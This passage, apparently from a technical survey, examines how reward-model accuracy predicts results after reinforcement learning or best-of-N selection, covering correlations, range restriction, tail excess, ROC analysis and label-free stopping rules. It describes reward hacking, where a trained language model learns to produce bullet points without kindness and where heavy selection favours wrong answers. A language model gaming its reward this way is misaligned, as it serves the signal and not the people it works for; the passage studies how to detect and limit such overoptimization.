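A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. Lai and colleagues compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's average performance on other tests collapsed with RRM-32B, while it kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

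Their explanation is that RRM-32B often makes the right choice for a bad reason. For example, when someone writes that their presentation went terribly, a reward model might correctly prefer the kinder of two replies but give its bullet points as the reason. This doesn't lower accuracy on test pairs as long as the better reply also has the bullet points. Under optimization, however, the language model can learn to produce bullet points without the kindness.

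To measure this, Lai and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the reward model chose the right answer and its reasons matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Ordinary accuracy on that benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with performance after training, while the stricter measure had a correlation of 0.95.

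The gap between 0.37 and 0.95 depends heavily on one run. There were only seven reward models, and the published tables give the figures for recalculating the correlations without RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | With reasons checked, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | With reasons checked, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
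| PPE preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The stricter measure, which checks the reasons, still predicts better in all three rows, but accuracy no longer looks useless when the collapsed model is left out. Leaving that model out is not quite fair to the stricter measure, though, because a collapse is what a developer wants to foresee. The most cautious reading is that accuracy ranked six of the reward models fairly well but did not predict the seventh's collapse.

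The stricter measure may partly reflect how closely a reward model resembles a strong language model, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and then judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them, though Lai and colleagues did check the judge against human annotators. In one case, training Qwen3-14B further on correct choices alone lowered its stricter score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the language model trained with it did slightly better, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

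### How much a low correlation means

All these studies compare few reward models, because testing each model requires a large sampling or training run. The table gives rough 95% intervals for some of the correlations, calculated as if the reward models in each study were an independent random sample.

| Measure and use | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy, human against GPT-4 answers; best-of-64 | 14 | 0.18 | −0.39 to 0.65 |
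| Maths accuracy, three right and three wrong varied answers; best-of-64 | 14 | 0.93 | 0.79 to 0.98 |
| HelpSteer3 accuracy; reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3 accuracy with reasons checked; reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Reward variance; reinforcement learning | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |

Shang and colleagues tested only 13 reward models, so even a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Their experiment is too small to show that harm-aware accuracy predicts results better than ordinary accuracy for any one language model, but the advantage appeared with several, which is some evidence that it is real.

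The outcomes are noisy too, particularly in reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues twice reported PPO results without a KL penalty, using the same reward models. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in the later one. Adding a moderate penalty raised it to 0.67, but that increase is hard to interpret because the correlation without a penalty differed by 0.13 between the two experiments.

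A correlation also shrinks when the reward models have similar accuracies, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. Suppose accuracy and results have a correlation r across a wide range of reward models, and someone then studies a group whose accuracies are only a fraction u as spread out. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it is constant, the correlation within the group is

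u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

In Kim and colleagues' data, pairwise accuracy on the varied answers ranged from 56% to 80% across all 14 reward models and had a correlation of 0.93 with best-of-64 results. Among the seven models with accuracies between 65% and 75%, the correlation fell to 0.72, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

In Lai and colleagues' study, the accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 72.9% and 76.3%, a spread about one fifth as large as in the maths study. With that spread, the formula would reduce a correlation of 0.93 to 0.45, not far from the 0.37 they found. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ so much, but it shows that a low correlation can be expected in such a narrow group, even if accuracy predicts results well over a wide range. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on growing portions of one dataset and found a much lower correlation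 than among reward models of different sizes. They suspected that the ten were too alike.

Range restriction can't explain every low correlation. On the RewardBench maths pairs, accuracy ranged from 15% to 99% and still didn't predict results, because the test gave high scores for the wrong things. Shang and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, so their low correlations probably have more to do with reinforcement learning or the small sample.

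Even in the maths study, accuracy ranked some similar reward models in the wrong order. Eurus 7B was more accurate than ReasonEval on the varied answers (70.6% against 65.9%), but ReasonEval got more problems right with best-of-64 (37.0% against 35.6%).

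## Measuring the top of the ranking directly

A developer can directly measure how well a reward model picks one answer out of 64, rather than inferring it from pairwise accuracy. This requires a pool of answers to each prompt, with a score and a true quality label for every answer. Using only part of the pool, or no labels, takes less work but gives less information.

### One pool for every N up to its size

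Suppose a pool holds K answers to one prompt, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. Best-of-N on this pool means picking N of the K answers at random and keeping the one with the highest score. The answer at rank j wins if it is among the N and the other N − 1 all come from the j − 1 answers below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens in C(j − 1, N − 1) of the C(K, N) possible draws. So

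best-of-N quality = Σ [C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)] × quality at rank j, with j running from N to K

Any N answers from the pool are statistically equivalent to N fresh ones, so the formula is also correct on average for new answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) traces the formula to the WebGPT project and to Gao and colleagues.

A reward model might score two pools of four answers each. Listed from lowest to highest score, the answers in the first pool are wrong, right, right, wrong, and those in the second are right, wrong, wrong, right. Each pool has four right-wrong pairs, and the model ranks two of them correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.5 on both pools.

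| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on ranks 1 to 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Accuracy and best-of-2 can't tell the pools apart, but one of them always fails at N = 4 and the other always succeeds.

Tied scores require a small change to the formula. If d answers share a score and c answers score lower, the tied group contributes its average quality times the probability that the highest-scoring draw falls in the group, which is [C(c + d, N) − C(c, N)] / C(K, N).

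The estimate is least precise when N is close to K. At N = K, only one draw is possible, so the result for a prompt is the quality of its top answer. A variance bound from Sarkar and Baichoo implies that a single prompt needs about 1,600 answers to guarantee a standard error below 0.1 for its best-of-64 success rate with any reward model. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the standard error to at most 2.2 percentage points, even with only 64 answers per prompt, if the goal is to measure performance on those specific prompts.

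### Tail excess

Tail excess is the average true quality of the top-scored answers minus the average over all answers to the prompt. In the two small pools, counting only the top answer, it is −0.5 and +0.5. Gui and colleagues calculated it from the top four of 32 answers, and from the top 1% of their larger pools. The scores affect tail excess only through their order, so rescaling them doesn't change it.

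A negative tail excess means that the answers the reward model scores highest are worse than random ones. To use the measure, a developer has to decide how many answers count as the top. Best-of-N draws most of its winners from roughly the top 1/N, so the top four of 32 correspond to an N of about 8. The average can hide a flaw in a narrower band. Suppose half of all answers are right and 62% of the top eighth are right, but the top 1% are all wrong. Tail excess for the top eighth is +12 points, but best-of-256 succeeds only about 5% of the time.

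The choice of width made a small difference on real data. With the top four, six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task described earlier had negative tail excess. With the top two, a seventh, in graduate-level science, did too. With the top eight, the tail excess for Eurus 7B on programming rose to +0.3 points, although its results clearly get worse after N = 2.

Tail excess can also be positive even when more selection lowers success. In the earlier example with Student-t errors, success falls after N = 11 but stays above the rate for random choice, and tail excess is positive no matter how narrow the band is.

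Finding the best N therefore requires the whole upper part of the quality-by-rank curve. The change from N to N + 1 depends most on whether quality rises or falls around quantile N/(N + 1), close to the current winner. A developer can also use the N at which results peak to locate a flaw. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu 3 8B reward model maths answers without the questions, the exact curve peaked at N = 3, which puts the turning point near the 75th percentile. The flaw was broad, and rank accuracy also fell, from 0.741 to 0.581. With the questions included, the curve nominally peaked at N = 68, near the 98.6th percentile, with no statistically clear fall afterwards.

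### Right and wrong answers at the highest scores

Tail excess mixes the reward model's skill with the difficulty of the prompt. If the language model already gets 95% of its answers right, tail excess can't exceed 5 points, however good the reward model is. The ratio of right to wrong answers at a given score separates the two. Let Λ be how common that score is among right answers, divided by how common it is among wrong ones. Then

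odds that an answer with that score is right = odds that a random answer is right × Λ

If 10% of answers are right, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A ratio of 9 at the top of the range multiplies those odds by 9, so the winner is right half the time. If the ratio approaches 1 as the score rises, selection eventually does no better than picking an answer at random, and if it approaches 0, selection eventually does worse.

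This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve. The highest scores belong to the curve's lower left corner, where the threshold lets through almost no wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues studied this corner using rejection sampling, here meaning that the system keeps drawing answers until one scores above a fixed threshold. If p is the share of right answers and the curve starts smoothly from zero, then as the threshold rises, success approaches

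slope × p / (slope × p + 1 − p)

Best-of-N accuracy approaches the same limit as N grows. With a slope of 7, the limit is 75% on a prompt where 30% of answers are right and 18% on one where 3% are right. If some right answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

With rejection sampling, the first gains from extra compute depend on the opposite corner of the curve, where the threshold removes only the worst answers. The two corners hardly constrain each other. Dorner and colleagues prove that this remains true even for concave curves, which rule out any decline in success. If success is still rising at some budget, the results so far fit both a concave curve that gives no further gain and another that leads to perfect selection. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also analyses resampling through the verifier's ROC curve, and accounts for the language model's coverage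 as well.

For a verifier that only passes or fails an answer, the corner reduces to two error rates. Wrongly accepted answers limit the success rate, as the earlier comparison of a lenient and a strict verifier showed. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that wrongly rejected answers only increase the number of samples needed. By their figures for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones, while GenPRM-7B accepts 52% and 26%. With ties counted as half, both have a pairwise accuracy of 63%, but the ratio of correct to wrong acceptance rates is 1.4 for Qwen-PRM-7B and 2.0 for GenPRM-7B. If half of the candidates were correct, their maximum success rates would be 58% and 67%. These maximums are only illustrative, because the error rates are for single steps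 and best-of-N can use finer scores than pass or fail.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a process reward model to avoid overrating wrong steps. It accepted 47% of wrong steps, compared with 69% for a baseline, and best-of-N accuracy improved by up to 33%. They changed both the training loss and the training pairs, so other improvements may have contributed to the accuracy gain.

The corner is hard to measure. If the slope changes where only 0.1% of wrong answers pass, a pool of 500 wrong answers contains an average of 0.5 from that region. Merging raw scores from many prompts into one large pool is unreliable because a reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts. Averaging over prompts by rank avoids this problem, but it can't measure higher in the ranking than each prompt's own pool allows.

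If a verifier outputs a probability that an answer is right, that probability can also be checked on winning answers alone. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* does this by comparing the stated probability with the actual outcome. The comparison can show that a verifier is overconfident about the answers it selects even when it is well calibrated on ordinary ones, but not whether the pool contained a better answer.

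### A direct comparison with rank accuracy

Gui and colleagues used the same 65 combinations to test whether tail excess predicts failures better than rank accuracy does. They split each combination's prompts in half and used each half once for calibration and once for testing, giving 130 cases. On the calibration half, they calculated the predictors and found the N, up to 32, that gave the best results. On the test half, they checked whether capping selection at that N clearly beat using all 32 answers.

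The cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 cases, eight in programming and one in graduate-level science. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor rates a random case where the cap clearly helped as riskier than a random case where it didn't. Average precision gives more weight to the cases a predictor rates riskiest, and random guessing would score about 0.07.

| Predictor | AUC (95% interval) | Average precision (95% interval) |
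|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 (0.954 to 0.998) | 0.825 (0.449 to 0.973) |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 (0.927 to 0.995) | 0.747 (0.337 to 0.953) |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 (0.133 to 0.589) | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.117) |

Tail excess's AUC is 0.012 higher than rank accuracy's, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.042, so the test doesn't establish that either is better. The nine positive and 121 negative cases form 1,089 pairs. Tail excess put about 19 of them in the wrong order, and rank accuracy about 30. The cases also aren't independent, because the two halves of a combination share a reward model and all the reward models scored the same answers.

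The spread of the top scores is the only predictor that needs no labels. It did worse than guessing, though its interval includes 0.5. This fits the earlier point that the same set of scores can occur whether the top-scored answers are right or wrong.

Rank accuracy did so well because the failing reward models ranked programs at about chance level or worse. Their flaws extended beyond the highest scores.

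The argument that accuracy does not determine the outcome applies to reward models that rank most answers well and fail only near the top, such as the simulated model with a rank accuracy of 0.828. None of the 65 combinations was clearly like this, so the test was unlikely to favour tail excess by much. It also stopped at N = 32, where the top few percent of answers matter less than at N = 256. The result is good evidence that accuracy detects the failures that were common among these reward models at moderate N, but it provides no evidence about failures in the top half percent.

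Even when tail excess predicts no better than rank accuracy, it has the practical advantage of indicating which N to avoid. A rank accuracy of 0.55 is only a general warning about the reward model. If tail excess is negative in the top eighth, results are likely to suffer around N = 8, but if it is negative only in the top 1%, best-of-8 would be nearly unaffected. A developer can also calculate tail excess for several tail widths from the same labels.

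(Gui and colleagues also ran a check with a crude scoring rule based on the length of an answer. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, and capping N clearly helped on three of them.)

### What a pool can't settle

A pool of K answers gives no information about best-of-N beyond N = K, where a rare flaw could still reverse any trend. Sampling the pool with replacement can extend the curve to any length, but it doesn't solve this problem. Sarkar and Baichoo drew up to 1,024 answers from pools of 100. The top answer in such a pool has a 47% chance of appearing among 64 draws and a 92% chance among 256, so at large N the curve mostly describes one answer per prompt.

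Even below K, a guarantee takes far more data than an estimate. Suppose an answer that outscores everything else turns up once in about 700 draws. It would appear in 9% of sets of 64, enough to change best-of-64 success by 9 points. To rule out an answer this frequent with 95% confidence, a tester would need to draw about 2,000 answers without finding one.

Using the curve to choose N requires more answers than estimating it. Chance errors make some points look better than they are, so a developer who picks the best point needs every point to be accurate at once. For 100 questions and every N up to 64, Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that 6,400 answers are enough for an unbiased estimate. Guaranteeing that all 64 estimates are within about 3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 192,000 answers with a standard fixed design. Their own method visits every question in each round and stops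 generating long runs of answers once the estimates for large N are precise enough. It needed 79,133 answers, which cost $1.91 to generate.

Kim and colleagues plot curves up to N = 1,024 on 500 problems, so each reward model had to score at least 512,000 answers. Labelling is less of a burden there, because a program checks the maths and the same labels can be used for every reward model.

Most answers don't need human labels if the tester goes through them in the order they were generated. Only an answer that the reward model scores above all earlier ones can become the winner at some N. The tenth answer does so with probability 1/10 and the hundredth with probability 1/100, so a sequence of 64 answers needs about five labels on average, and one of 256 needs about six. Sarkar and Baichoo's method used this shortcut and needed only 6,160 labels for 79,133 answers. The pool formula gets more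 information from each answer by averaging over every possible draw, but it requires labels for all of them.

These measurements may not hold for answers from a different language model. With Eurus 7B as the reward model, success between its peak and N = 32 fell by 1 point on programs by Llama 3 8B and by 18 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Pooling the two sets of programs gives an average that is accurate for neither model. A language model that supplies few of the pool's answers but many of its top-scored ones can also dominate the pool's tail excess.

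### Choosing N with labels

A developer with a labelled pool can cap N at the value where the measured curve peaks. Choosing and evaluating the cap on the same prompts would exaggerate its benefit, so Gui and colleagues used a separate half of the prompts for each. In their full procedure, they applied the cap only when tail excess on the calibration half was negative, and otherwise kept N at 32.

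Across all 65 combinations, this raised success by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using N = 32. On the six combinations with negative tail excess, the gain was 9.2 points. A softer alternative picks at random among all 32 answers, with probabilities that rise with an answer's rank, and uses the calibration half to set how steeply they rise. It also gained 9.2 points on those six combinations.

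If the quality-by-rank curve has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first N where one more answer no longer helps. This rule can fail when the curve has several turns, as in the earlier example where the curve fell at N = 300 and recovered by N = 50,000. On a flat curve, random error determines where the developer stops, but the choice of N has little effect on quality.

Flat curves seem to be common. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 pools, each pairing a set of answers to maths, science or general knowledge questions with a reward model or other verifier. The median curve came within about 3 points of its best value by N = 10, and 174 of the 185 did so by N = 64. Across these and 32 further pools, some of them from programming, no curve had fallen more than about 3 points below its peak by N = 64. For tasks like these, the usual benefit of measuring the curve is saving computing power.

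A flat curve can also mean that the scores are too weak to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In a new experiment with 100 questions, Sarkar and Baichoo used the language model's own average log-probability as the score. Success rose from 73.6% with one answer to only 76.7% with 64, although at least one of the 64 was right 96.0% of the time.

### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that decides when to stop on each prompt from the scores alone. It works as follows:

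1. Generate at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the distribution with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
4. If the wrong answers have the wider spread, calculate the crossover n* from the two means and spreads. Stop if the number of answers so far has reached n*, and otherwise generate more and fit again.

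The third step replaces the missing labels with an assumption. The assumption was good on average, since right answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers for all six reward models in the three settings for which Yano and colleagues report score statistics. But it can fail on individual prompts. For example, if the language model gets every answer wrong, the fit still produces two groups, and the rule treats one as right.

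The table compares ordinary best-of-8,192 with the stopping rule. "Hacked" again means the problems where selection helps at first and later favours wrong answers.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with rule | Hacked, no stopping | Hacked, with rule | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
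| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen AI 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a fifth to a third of the computing power with almost no loss of overall accuracy. At a planned N of 256, it saves 13% to 21% and lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points. It is much weaker as protection against overoptimization. On the hacked problems, it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost between N = 32 and N = 8,192 with each of these reward models.

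This is partly because n* can lie well beyond the best N and is extremely sensitive to errors in the estimated spreads. The rule also refits the mixture as answers arrive, so it has many chances to stop on an unlucky fit.

To avoid mistaking wrong answers for right ones, Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the two means are at least 1 point apart. In their data, this cut the share of cases where stopping could do harm from 1.4% to 0.4%, and the share where it could help from 71% to 57%. But reward models score on different scales. On competition maths problems answered by Llama 3 8B, the mean scores of right and wrong answers are about 7 points apart for one Skywork model and 0.9 for the Allen AI model. A 1-point threshold would rarely affect the first and would often prevent stopping with the second, so a developer would have to set the threshold relative to the spread of the scores.

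A fixed cap of 32 does better than the stopping rule on the hacked problems. With Skywork 1.7B, the cap gives 15.8% on those problems, against 7.9% for the rule, but only 32.6% on all problems, against 37.3%. To get the better result on both, we would need to know in advance which prompts are at risk, and we can tell this only roughly from the scores alone.
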